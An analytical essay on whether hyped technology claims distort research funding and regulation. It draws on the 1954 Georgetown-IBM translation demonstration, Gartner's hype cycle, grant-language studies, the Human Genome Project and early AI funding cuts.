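# Do inflated technology claims distort research and regulation? Evidence from past hype cycles and from AI

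## What is an inflated claim, and how could we tell that it distorted anything?

An inflated claim is a statement about what a technology can do, or will do by a given date, that goes beyond the evidence available when someone made it. New technologies usually need money, and sometimes new laws, before anyone knows how well they will work, and the promises people make to get them are sometimes inflated. Hype is a wave of inflated claims that many people repeat and act on. Critics often complain that it distorts research and regulation. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) warned that when people overestimate a technology, the public may end up with dangerous products, researchers with a narrower choice of projects, and governments with bad policy. Such warnings are hard to check because we would need to work out what would have happened without the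 hype.

A 1954 demonstration of machine translation is a good small example. On 7 January, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer turned Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and reporters. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), put the number of sentences at "more than sixty"; Paul Garvin, the Georgetown University linguist who wrote the rules, later printed 49 of them. The machine held 250 Russian words and six rules. Garvin and his colleague Leon Dostert had chosen the sentences in advance. One newspaper headline was "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English", and Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* quotes several others like it.

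The program translated by matching codes. The dictionary entry for the Russian *mayor* carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the program printed the pair in reverse order, as "major general". Other rules chose between two English meanings or left a word out. No rule looked much further than the neighbouring word, and the sample had no questions, negatives or compound sentences.

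Dostert predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, and called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Kenny (1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, printed both the forecast and the caveat, but went from several languages to all of them, telling readers to expect machines within a few years that would translate every language equally well. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, saw "no foreseeable limits" to the words the device could store or the languages it could handle.

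### What makes a claim inflated

Dostert's forecast was inflated, though less so than the newspapers' versions of it. At the demonstration, he guessed that a hundred rules would cover 20,000 words. Six rules written to fit sixty-odd sentences could not support that guess, even at the time. The forecast would count as inflated even if machine translation had not later disappointed its backers.

An inflated claim goes beyond the evidence available when it is made, so it can still come true. A reporter for the New York Herald Tribune wrote in 1954 that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", picking the right sense of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins found no sign that Dostert or Garvin had said so and thinks the reporter probably made it up. Translation software now handles that sentence easily, but nobody in 1954 had any evidence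 that it would. A forecast can also fail without having been inflated. Analog high-definition television lost out to the better digital kind, but someone who forecast good sales for the analog sets might have had working sets and interested buyers as evidence.

Claims also vary in how much evidence supports them. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) describes a spectrum of hype that runs from uncertain but scientifically well-founded predictions, through conjecture, to the absurd. Under the definition above, a well-founded prediction isn't inflated, however excited the person making it may be.

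Telling whether a claim is inflated takes evidence, though some scholars think evidence is the wrong thing to look at. Powers, a communication scholar, defined hype in 2012 as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion", which ends in a crisis of value. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, builds on this and argues that the people who drive hype are not exactly lying, but don't much care whether what they say is true. On this view, pointing out that a claim is implausible misses how hype works, which is through emotion and an audience that passes it on. This seems right about how claims spread, and it explains why Dostert's caveats spread less widely than the forecast. But Bareis's own definition of hype also requires the promises to be exaggerated and implausible, which can only be checked against evidence.

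Different kinds of claim need different evidence. "This machine translates Russian" is a claim about present ability, and a sceptic could have tested it in an afternoon with sentences that Garvin had not seen. "Within five years" is a claim about a date, and needs a record of how fast the work has gone and some idea of the problems left. Claims about economic value also need evidence about costs and customers, since many things that work don't sell. Claims about danger need evidence that the harm is possible and some grounds for judging how likely it is. Bareis counts talk of apocalypse as part of the hype about chatbots. It can be, but a warning, like a promise, is inflated only if it goes further than the evidence supports.

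Claims about the far future are especially hard to judge as inflated or not. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises so distant and vague that nobody can check them in the present. The main example is artificial general intelligence (a system able to do any intellectual task a person can). The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a promise with no date and no definition can never fail. Distance alone is less of a problem, because a forecast for 2050 can rest on better evidence than one for next spring. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes from the start that such a system is not technically feasible, which is most of what an argument about inflation would have to establish.

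### The hype cycle

Many people get their picture of hype from a chart. Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on technology, introduced its "hype cycle" in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained to Gartner's clients how a technology moves along the curve:

1. At the *technology trigger*, a breakthrough, a press release or a public demonstration attracts attention, while only laboratory prototypes exist. (New York in January 1954 would do nicely.)
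2. Publicity climbs to the *peak of inflated expectations*. Start-ups crowd in and a few bold firms run trials. The first products are expensive and awkward, and their faults begin to show.
3. In the *trough of disillusionment*, some trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. Others go on improving their products.
4. On the *slope of enlightenment*, customers learn what the technology is good for and buy second- and third-generation versions. At the start of this climb, often well under 5 percent of the potential market has adopted it.
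5. The *plateau of productivity* begins at roughly 30 percent adoption, when mainstream buyers arrive.

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies follow this pattern because it always involves people, and people don't change. Researchers have tried to test this claim.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas for power stations), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that scholars had had little success verifying the cycle by experiment. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016),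 in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies there too.

None of that shows how many technologies follow the curve. In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended work that the investor Michael Mullany did in 2016. Using Gartner's past placements of technologies on the curve and some calculations of its own, the column estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Many others spread without going through that cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never come out.

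*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, in which most passed through all five stages, whereas The Economist found that only a fifth did. The results may differ because of which technologies each count included and how strictly it defined a stage. The lower figure deserves somewhat more weight, because analysts who believe in the curve will tend to place technologies along it, which should raise the share, and The Economist still found only a fifth.

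The deeper problem is that it is hard to think of a technology's history that would contradict the chart. Gartner's analysts position each technology by consensus, and early on they rely more on the amount of hype than on the state of the product. The same technology can sit at different points on different charts. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. The full cycle may take two years or two decades. Some technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenixes" repeat the cycle, and "ghosts" get stuck. Even the vertical axis has changed, from "visibility" in 2003 to "expectations" in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024).

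Recent AI has the same problem. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) placed generative AI, which produces text and images, just past the peak, which on the curve means disappointment comes next. In 2026 Gartner reported that organisations were worried about reliability and returns but were also speeding up their adoption of AI agents. A believer and a sceptic could each argue that this is or isn't a trough, and the chart gives them no way to settle it.

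Even if the curve were perfect, it would still track attention, which can rise and collapse without changing any budget or law.

### Distortion, and four tests for it

Distortion is the difference between the decision someone made and the one they would have made with an accurate account of the technology. We can only estimate the second decision because it never happened, and the money that followed the 1954 demonstration shows how unreliable that estimate can be.

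In the longer of two histories, Hutchins treats Georgetown's funding as an immediate result of the demonstration. The university received some $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million, which came from the Central Intelligence Agency through the National Science Foundation. But *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) had reported that no official support arrived until June 1956, more than two years after the headlines, and that Soviet interest in translation seemed at the time to have prompted it. There were also other reasons to expect money, since a Defense Department official had told researchers in 1952 that government funds would probably be forthcoming, and Dostert was a good friend of the CIA's director. However, Soviet researchers had read about the New York demonstration and built a similar system, so the publicity may have led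 to the grant indirectly, by encouraging the Soviet work.

Hutchins concludes that American agencies accepted optimistic predictions "far too uncritically", which is probably true. But the agencies badly wanted to read Russian, so they might have given Georgetown some money even if the predictions had been sober. The demonstration most likely increased the funding or brought it sooner, by an amount nobody can now work out.

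A claim about distortion therefore has to get through four tests:

1. Was the claim inflated when someone made it?
2. Did decision-makers rely on it?
3. Did their decision change because of it?
4. Can anyone measure the cost?

In an invented case, a company tells a transport ministry that its sensor finds cracks in bridges as well as a human inspector does. Its evidence is a trial on twelve new steel bridges in dry weather. The ministry stops paying for research on ultrasound scanning and drops the rule that an engineer must inspect every bridge once a year.

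The claim was inflated, because most of the country's bridges are old and concrete and the trial included none of those. It would still have been inflated if the sensor later turned out to work on concrete. The minutes of the ministry's meetings cite the trial as the reason for both decisions, so the second test looks easy, although officials sometimes record a respectable reason for something they had already decided. The third test gives different results for the two decisions. A budget paper from six months earlier, before anyone at the ministry had heard of the sensor, shows that the ministry already meant to end the ultrasound programme, so the sensor was only an excuse for doing so. But no one had planned to drop the inspection rule, and a neighbouring country with similar bridges and no sales visit kept its own, so the claim probably did change that decision. To estimate the cost,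 one would compare how late the two countries found their cracks and how much they spent on repairs, then subtract what the first country saved on inspectors. This assumes that the two countries had similar weather and traffic.

Most accusations of hype never reach the third test. Critics often show only that a claim was silly and that a minister repeated it.

Passing the third test doesn't prove a loss either, because an inflated promise can direct money towards something useful. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on machine translation in the year of the demonstration, and groups in Seattle, London, Milan and Cambridge followed. Hutchins counts the demonstration as a stimulus to all of them. Promises can also affect research after it is funded. Once funders accept a promise, it can become a target that researchers must work towards, which scholars call the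 promise-requirement cycle.

Inflated claims can distort law in more ways than they can distort spending. The ministry loosened a rule when it dropped inspections. If a rival company had frightened it with an unsupported story that the sensor's signals weaken welds, it might have tightened the law and banned the device. It might have put off a planned rule on ultrasound scanning because it expected sensors to make scanning pointless soon. Or it might have ordered every bridge owner to fit, by 2032, a sensor more accurate than any on sale. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing rule. Legislators sometimes write one on purpose, to make industry invent the missing product, so the product's absence doesn't show that anyone fooled them. To judge that, we have to ask whether they had good reason to think it would arrive in time.

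Delay is the hardest of these to spot, because there are few documents about laws that were never written. In an interview in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), Belsunces Gonçalves argued that talk of AI's dangers and possibilities makes it look inevitable, so that the state seems obliged to adapt to the industry. That may well happen, but to show it in a particular case, one would need to find a rule that officials were ready to write but didn't, and a reason to think the talk stopped them.

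### Why the famous cases mislead

Most of what people know about hype comes from historians and journalists writing about promises that fooled governments and then failed. These cases are a poor sample for learning how often promises do damage. Someone who studied only bankrupt companies would learn that nearly all of them had borrowed money, but not whether borrowing is usually a mistake. The sample leaves out inflated claims that everyone ignored, inflated claims that did no harm, and sober claims that led to bad decisions. Linden and Fenn mention that text messaging and instant messaging spread without much fanfare, and few people have written about the hype around text messaging.

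People who sell technology have the opposite habit, and remember the winners. The airplane comes up a great deal.

The other difficulty is that hindsight makes doubters look wiser than they were. In June 1949 Max Zeldner wrote to the New York Herald Tribune to question whether machines could translate at all. In the mid-1960s, after a decade of disappointing results, his letter would have looked shrewd. It looks much less so today, when a phone can translate a conversation, though his reasons have not changed. Linden and Fenn's 2003 list illustrates a similar problem. It classed video on demand as a ghost, meaning a technology that basically worked but that too few people wanted. A study of failed promises written that year could reasonably have included a chapter on it.

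A fairer check is whether anyone with the same evidence gave a specific reason for doubt at the time. Neil Macdonald did in 1954, a month after the demonstration. He was excited about the prospects, but he told readers of the magazine *Computers and Automation* that "a vast amount of work" remained, because the machine had handled only 250 words and six sentence structures.

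## How do inflated promises move research money, and is that always a loss?

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology affect research before anyone knows whether they will be met. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced the field to readers of a technology management journal. The Expectations Network, which scholars set up in 2002, holds that new fields often depend on visionary claims and that early hype is often far out of proportion to the results.

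Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements, and used the worldwide race to build high-definition television as one example. This promise-requirement cycle is one of the field's central ideas.

Suppose a few chemists announce that a sodium battery could store enough solar power to run a city overnight, and that they could have one ready in ten years. According to Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a promise needs a problem that people already think is urgent and someone credible to make it. The chemists have both. An energy ministry believes them and sets up a sodium battery programme with a budget and a ten-year deadline. The promise is now a requirement, because anyone who applies to the programme has to show how their work will help to deliver the battery, and reviewers mark the proposal on that. Even a chemist who only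 wants to know why certain salts crystallise the way they do has to explain how the answer would help to build the battery.

The programme also makes the promise look better founded than it was, because outsiders see dozens of laboratories working on sodium and take that as a sign that it is promising. A neighbouring country starts its own programme so as not to fall behind. After five years the ministry asks for results, and the battery works only in a beaker. The chemists need their funding renewed, and it is awkward to ask for more money while promising less, so their next proposal promises at least as much as the last one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in researchers' dealings with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

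Joly also considers the projects that lose out. A technology that gets early support improves through use, as production gets cheaper, users learn, and others develop products to go with it. Technologies without early support can disappear, even if they would have improved just as much. In Joly's example, promoters of genetically modified crops presented plant breeding as an old technology with little left to give. Research on agro-ecology, which tries to raise yields by managing a farm's whole ecosystem, lost ground that was then very hard to recover. Joly may be right, but if agro-ecology never got the money, there is no evidence of how well it would have done with it.

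All of this can happen without an inflated promise. A ministry with an accurate account of sodium might have set up the same programme, and a target can be a good way to organise research. The cycle explains why a promise continues to influence funding once a funder has accepted it. To say that the money went to the wrong place, we also need to know what the alternatives were and how much their supporters were exaggerating too.

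### Why a general discount doesn't help

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, a battery or a pump, which cost the same and would each be worth 100 if they worked. The battery's true chance of working is 10 percent and the pump's is 20 percent, so their expected values (the chance multiplied by the payoff) are 10 and 20. The battery team claims a 40 percent chance and the pump team claims 25 percent. A funder who believes them both picks the battery and loses 10 in expected value.

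Many experienced funders mentally discount every claim, but a discount applied equally to everyone doesn't change the ranking. If a funder halves both claims here, the battery still leads, 20 to 12.5.

Now suppose both teams double their true odds, so that the battery team claims 20 percent and the pump team 40. The pump still ranks first, as it should, but the funder may spend too much overall. Say each project costs 15 and the funder has money for both. On the true odds only the pump is worth funding, but the doubled odds make both look worthwhile, so the funder spends 15 on a battery project worth 10. A budget that has grown too large can also collapse later. In the mathematical model in *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026), too much investment is enough to set off cycles of boom and bust.

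Halving every claim corrects the error when both teams have doubled their odds, but it can do harm when the teams have exaggerated unequally. At face value, the battery at 40 and the pump at 25 are both worth more than their cost of 15 each, so the funder backs both, spends 30 and gets 30 back on average. Halving the claims puts the battery at 20 and the pump at 12.5. The funder then rejects the pump, whose team exaggerated less, and loses 5 on average by backing only the battery.

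Money goes to the wrong project because teams exaggerate by different amounts, so each team's claims need their own correction. If the battery team's past claims were four times its results and the pump team's were 1.25 times, dividing each new claim by that team's factor gives the correct figures, 10 percent for the battery and 20 percent for the pump.

In practice, a team's record is usually too short to show whether it inflates its promises. A team that truthfully claims a 40 percent chance of success on each project will still fail three times in a row more than a fifth of the time, so three failures prove little. At most one success in ten attempts would be much better evidence, because an honest team would do that badly less than one time in twenty. But few teams have completed ten comparable projects, and new teams have completed none. Checking records is still better than discounting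 every team's claims equally, provided that funders write down what each team promised and later compare it with the results.

### What promotional words do for a grant application

Exaggeration is hard to measure in real proposals because nobody knows a project's true odds of success, so several groups have counted promotional words instead. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported between 1985 and 2020. They counted an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30 percent of the uses they judged, the writer could have dropped it or chosen a plainer word without losing information. Of the 139 adjectives on their list, 130 became more common, and "novel" gained the most. The share of summaries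 containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72 percent in 1985 to 97 percent in 2020.

The rise may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Millar and colleagues judged each adjective by how applicants used it in 2020, so they would tend to miss boasts that had gone out of fashion since 1985. They also studied only successful applications, so they acknowledge that they can't say whether the wording helped anyone win money.

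Some of the rise is probably due to applicants following NIH's guidance. NIH tells them that reviewers will score proposals on "innovation" and "significance", among other things, so leaving out the word "innovative" would seem risky. This looks like the promise-requirement cycle on a very small scale.

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers 16,730 grant applications, both funded and rejected. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a very large Danish charity, received 13,520 of them. The other 3,210 came from a single American university and went to NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF). Peng and colleagues measured the share of each proposal's words that came from Millar's list, typically about one in a hundred, and compared it with the funding decision. They controlled for factors including the year, the type of grant,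 the length and readability of the text, and the applicant's record.

At Novo Nordisk, each additional percentage point of promotional words in a proposal was associated with about 46 percent higher odds of funding. A proposal with the typical share of promotional words had an estimated 14.8 percent chance of being funded. Doubling that share, which adds nearly 30 promotional words to a proposal of average length, was associated with a chance of about 20 percent. Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), a business school's article about the research, reported a 46 percent increase in likelihood, which overstates the effect because odds aren't the same as probability. Among the American applications the link was weaker, at roughly 34 percent higher odds for each percentage point.

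Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, found much the same in 11,535 biomedical applications. For each extra percentage point of promotional words, the odds of funding were 1.47 times as high at Novo Nordisk and 1.51 times as high at NIH, though the NIH figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.11. This is weak confirmation, because the two papers used the same word list and appear to share much of their data. The youngest applicants used more promotional words than the oldest (1.2 percent of words against 0.8), people asking for the most money used more than those asking for the least (1.1 against 0.9), and men used slightly more than women. If promotional wording is exaggeration, then some groups exaggerate more than others, and that unevenness is what misdirects money.

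But it is far from clear that these words are exaggerations. Millar's list includes "senior", "international" and "systematic", which may accurately describe a researcher or a plan. None of these studies compared what a proposal claimed with the evidence its author had, so they can't show that any claim was inflated, which is the first of the four tests.

Peng and colleagues also found that more promotional proposals scored higher on novelty. They rated a Novo Nordisk proposal as more novel if its references combined earlier work in ways that other scientists rarely do. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a novelty score 1.4 points higher, compared with a median score of about 8. Funded projects whose proposals were more promotional also led to papers in more highly cited journals. By this measure, applicants who call their work novel tend to be doing more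 novel work, and an accurate description that helps someone win a grant does not distort funding.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the novelty score had no significant link with funding at Novo Nordisk. Reviewers may instead have been responding to some other merit that the scores miss, to good writing, or to the words themselves.

To test how promotional words affect a proposal's tone, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms, so that "a revolutionary innovation" might become "a different innovation". They repeated the random swaps 100 times for each proposal. A language model trained on scientific papers then scored how positive each version sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, the score fell for more than 88 percent of the NSF proposals and more than 92 percent of the NIH ones.

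Taking positive words out of a text naturally makes it less positive, and no reviewer saw the altered proposals or made a decision about them. When Peng and colleagues put the positivity score and the share of promotional words into the same analysis, the words still predicted funding but the positivity score did not, which also counts against the idea that the words work by sounding positive. A direct experiment would give reviewers the same proposals with and without the promotional words, and Peng and colleagues say they hope someone will run a similar study.

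Brian Uzzi, who worked on the study, told Kellogg Insight that scientists use such language "in a judicious way", and that those with innovative work should use more of it. But anyone can follow that advice, whether or not their work is innovative. Reviewers can learn something from the words only while some applicants use them sparingly. If everyone used twice as many, reviewers would learn no more than they do now.

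Chatbots now help write many proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined every NIH and NSF proposal from two large American universities for 2021 to 2025, including the rejected ones. To estimate how much of each proposal's summary a language model had written or altered, they compared the summary's vocabulary with that of human summaries from 2021 and a chatbot's rewrites of those 2021 summaries. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of estimated use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. At NSF, they found no significant link.

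Qian and colleagues compared each scientist's proposals with the same scientist's other proposals, so the result can't be explained only by better scientists using chatbots more. It is still a correlation, because scientists might use chatbots mainly on the proposals they care most about. The result also isn't directly about promotional words or inflated claims.

Promotional words were associated with unusual combinations of earlier work, but Qian and colleagues found that chatbot use was associated with proposals closer to what the agency had recently funded. To check that this wasn't just a matter of style, they had a chatbot rewrite the 2021 summaries, and the summaries' measured distance from earlier projects hardly changed. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian guesses that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that are sure to produce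 papers. If so, some of the money may go to projects that promise something familiar more than to those that promise something grand.

Funders do look at applicants' records, in a way. In Peng's data, applicants with more citations and more past grants did better. But past grants show how often earlier funders believed an applicant, and the battery team might have many of them.

### The case for too much optimism

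So far exaggeration has looked like a cost, or at best harmless. Some economists and physicists think it often does good.

Part of their case is that a promise can help make itself true. Joly compares this to a bank run, in which people who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Nerlich (2017) describes how a vision of the future leads people to invest and act in ways that help bring it about. If the battery's chance was only 10 percent partly because few good chemists were working on it, an inflated claim of 40 percent might attract enough of them to raise the true chance to 25 percent.

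That would support the funder's choice less than it seems to, because the same money and chemists might have raised the pump's chance of success from 20 to 40 percent. When a promise comes true because everyone backed it, its success doesn't show that it was the best one to back.

The other part of the case is that inflated promises can increase the total amount of money invested. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, argued in *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) that without bubbles, people take no large risks and society stagnates. His broad definition of a bubble covers any project in which excessive expectations lead to unreasonable investment. The economist Carlota Perez has argued that financial manias pay for the canals, railways and cables that a new technology needs, and that other people put them to good use after the crash. William Janeway, a venture capitalist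 for more than 40 years, reached a conclusion similar to Sornette's in 2012, according to *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014).

Sornette's version is too strong, because venture capital funds routinely take large risks by spreading their money over many companies, knowing that most will fail. But the underlying argument is sound. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) cites the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in 1959 that private investors put too little into basic research because they can't be sure the benefits will go to them rather than to someone else.

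A bubble could correct this in the pump example. Suppose the investor would capture only half of the pump's payoff, and the rest would go to customers and imitators. On the true odds, the investor expects 10 (20 percent of 50) for an outlay of 15 and declines, although the pump's expected value to everyone together is 20. If the pump team claims twice the true odds, the investor expects 20 and invests. On average, the investor then loses 5 and the customers and imitators gain 10, so society gains 5.

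So an inflated claim can produce a better decision than an accurate one, because the investor unknowingly pays for other people's benefits. A government that understood the situation could have got the same pump without anyone being deceived, by offering the investor a subsidy of a little over 5. People who defend bubbles therefore need to show what a bubble left behind, who paid for it, and whether a more honest arrangement could have delivered it for less.

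Most of the evidence covers only the losses. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, reported on some 200 booms that required a lot of building, such as those in British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. A bust of that size could leave behind a railway that people use for a century or a factory that nobody wants, and it's impossible to tell which from the share price.

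Inflated promises can also harm people who had nothing to do with the boom. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, write that failed expectations have in some cases severely damaged the reputation of professions, institutions and industry. After a bust, an applicant who makes sober claims may find it harder to get funding because others exaggerated.

### The Human Genome Project as a bubble

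Gisler and colleagues tested the argument on the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. At a meeting in June 1986, the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert estimated that this would cost a dollar a letter, or about $3 billion, which caused an uproar. Younger scientists feared the project would take money from the ordinary grants they depended on. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, still backed the idea, at $200 million a year for about 15 years. The project officially began in October 1990.

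Supporters relied heavily on the promise of medical benefits. Gisler and colleagues write that when researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, they were certain a therapy would soon follow.

Private money came later. Gilbert tried to start a genome company in 1987 and couldn't raise the funds. Within about five years venture capitalists were seeking out university geneticists, and by 1993 private spending on genomics in the United States roughly matched government and charity spending. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the whole genome in three years for $300 million. That September the leaders of the public project moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003. The two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence essentially complete in April 2003.

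Gisler and colleagues call this a social bubble, in which enthusiasts encourage one another to make commitments that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not support. They think the public gained from it, because the competition got the project finished early and reduced the burden on taxpayers.

Gisler and colleagues' financial evidence is weaker than it first appears. An index of American biotechnology shares nearly quadrupled between 1998 and March 2000, then crashed. But all technology shares were soaring at the time, so they divided the biotechnology index by the Nasdaq index to account for the wider boom. The ratio stayed roughly flat until the end of November 1999, then shot up for about three months. For most of the boom, biotechnology shares rose about as fast as technology shares in general, so any bubble specific to genetics was brief.

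The scientists promised a genome sequence in about 15 years for about $3 billion and delivered it early, so their technical forecast was, if anything, cautious. The inflated promise was quick cures, and disappointment with genomic medicine followed. Gisler and colleagues think the hope of finding disease genes was the most likely reason the government and the public welcomed the project. The promise of cures may well therefore pass the second test, that decision-makers relied on it.

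The third test, whether the promise changed the decision, is harder to pass. The Department of Energy, which started the first federal genome programme, already had a mandate to study what radiation does to human health, and its laboratories were used to large projects. A report for Congress listed maps and databases that biologists could use straight away, whether or not cures followed. Congress also seems to have been cautious about spending. In 1992 the two agencies' genome budgets came to about $165 million, while the original plan, adjusted for inflation, called for $219 million. The promised cures probably helped to keep the money coming, but an accurate account of the medical prospects might have produced a similar project on a slightly smaller budget.

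The project left behind a sequence that anyone can look up in a free public database, and much cheaper sequencing. By 2010, a company was preparing to sell a complete human genome sequence for $5,000. But Gisler and colleagues saw little progress in diagnosis and treatment by then, and expected the medical benefits to take decades.

Taxpayers and charities paid for the public project, and shareholders and venture capitalists paid for its rivals. People who bought biotechnology shares at the peak in March 2000 lost heavily at first, but the index passed its old record in much less than a year, so investors who held a broad range of companies soon recovered their losses. It is harder to say whether younger scientists lost grants, as they had feared. Federal research spending rose every year, which makes outright cuts less likely, but some of the increase might otherwise have gone to them.

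Comparing Celera's $300 million with the public project's $3 billion is a poor way to judge whether the sequence could have cost less, because the two figures cover different things. The larger one also included genetic maps, the genomes of mice, flies and worms, new technology and studies of ethics. Celera benefited from public money too. Venter conceded that the public project's data had been useful, and Celera's machines were developed from ones that publicly funded scientists had built at Caltech in 1986.

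Waiting for cheaper machines would also have saved money, but the machines became cheaper partly because of the project. The early finish is the best evidence for the bubble's value, since the public project changed its schedule within months of Venter's announcement. The saving to taxpayers is only inferred from that early finish.

A cheaper approach may have been available earlier. Venter's method shredded a whole genome into small fragments and used a computer to reassemble them from their overlapping ends. NIH had insisted that this wouldn't work and refused to pay for it. In 1995 Venter's institute used it to sequence a bacterium in about a year. NIH's doubts were still reasonable, because the bacterium's genome had only 1.8 million letters and the human genome has three billion. But NIH could have paid for a trial on a larger genome, such as the fruit fly's, which has 180 million letters.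 Celera and a publicly funded team used the same method on the fruit fly in 1999.

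## What did the first promises of thinking machines do to research?

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first programs that proved theorems in logic, forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every job in an organisation. He thought it would take only a decade to copy the brain's ability to solve problems. He expected the future workforce to have fewer scientists and executives and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts are elephant drivers). The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. The forecast was inflated even for 1960, because a few programs that proved theorems were very weak evidence that machines could soon do every job in an organisation.

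American military agencies paid for most early AI research, and between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s several funders in the United States and Britain cut their support. Many histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointment. The usual explanation for the cuts is that researchers promised too much and the funders eventually noticed. This explanation is based mainly on four cuts, and overpromising explains some of them much better than others.

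### Machine translation

After the 1954 demonstration in New York, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for about ten years of research on machine translation. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies. Two committee members had worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins (1996), had become disillusioned with it.

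ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons for a government to support machine translation research: it might be good science relevant to an agency's work, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly paid for the practical benefits, so it judged the results by those. The promise-requirement cycle thus worked against the researchers. Because they had promised a cheap way to read Russian, good linguistics was no longer enough to justify their funding.

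The committee compared machines with people on cost, speed and quality. The Air Force's machine translations, which human editors corrected, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The price gap is a bit smaller than it looks, because Russian has no articles and an English translation usually has more words than the original. The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days on average, while the Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

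On translation quality, ALPAC cited a test in which people read the same Russian physics documents in different translations. Readers of the raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the machine output reduced the differences to 11 and 13 percent. The committee also printed samples from a space biology article, in which guinea pigs came out as "maritime piglets" and cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

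The lack of any need for the machines seems to have settled the matter. The committee wrote, "The problem is not to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation." The freelancers' office had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

Hutchins criticizes the committee on several points. It remarked that the output of 1954 was more readable than that of the 1960s, but the 1954 program handled only sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems translated ordinary articles. The committee considered only American officials and scientists who wanted to read Russian, and ignored business. Its well-known figure of $20 million spent in ten years included a good deal of spending on things other than machine translation, including $59,000 for the committee itself, and Hutchins puts the true sum nearer $12 or 13 million. Some users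 were also satisfied with machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly read unedited machine translations because they arrived quickly, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty".

Still, Hutchins agrees that the committee was right about the quality, and the committee's recommendations were more generous than its reputation suggests. It wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and to judge it as science. It also wanted money for practical aids, such as glossaries that a computer prints for a particular document. In a West German trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 percent longer on average. Some of the committee's reviewers feared that officials would read the report and stop funding linguistics as well, so the chairman,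 John Pierce, added a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year to support it at four or five centres.

The officials did roughly what the reviewers had feared. Slocum (1985) wrote that agencies followed the committee's advice except on long-term linguistics, where spending fell. By 1973 the government was funding three machine translation projects, and by late 1975 it was funding none.

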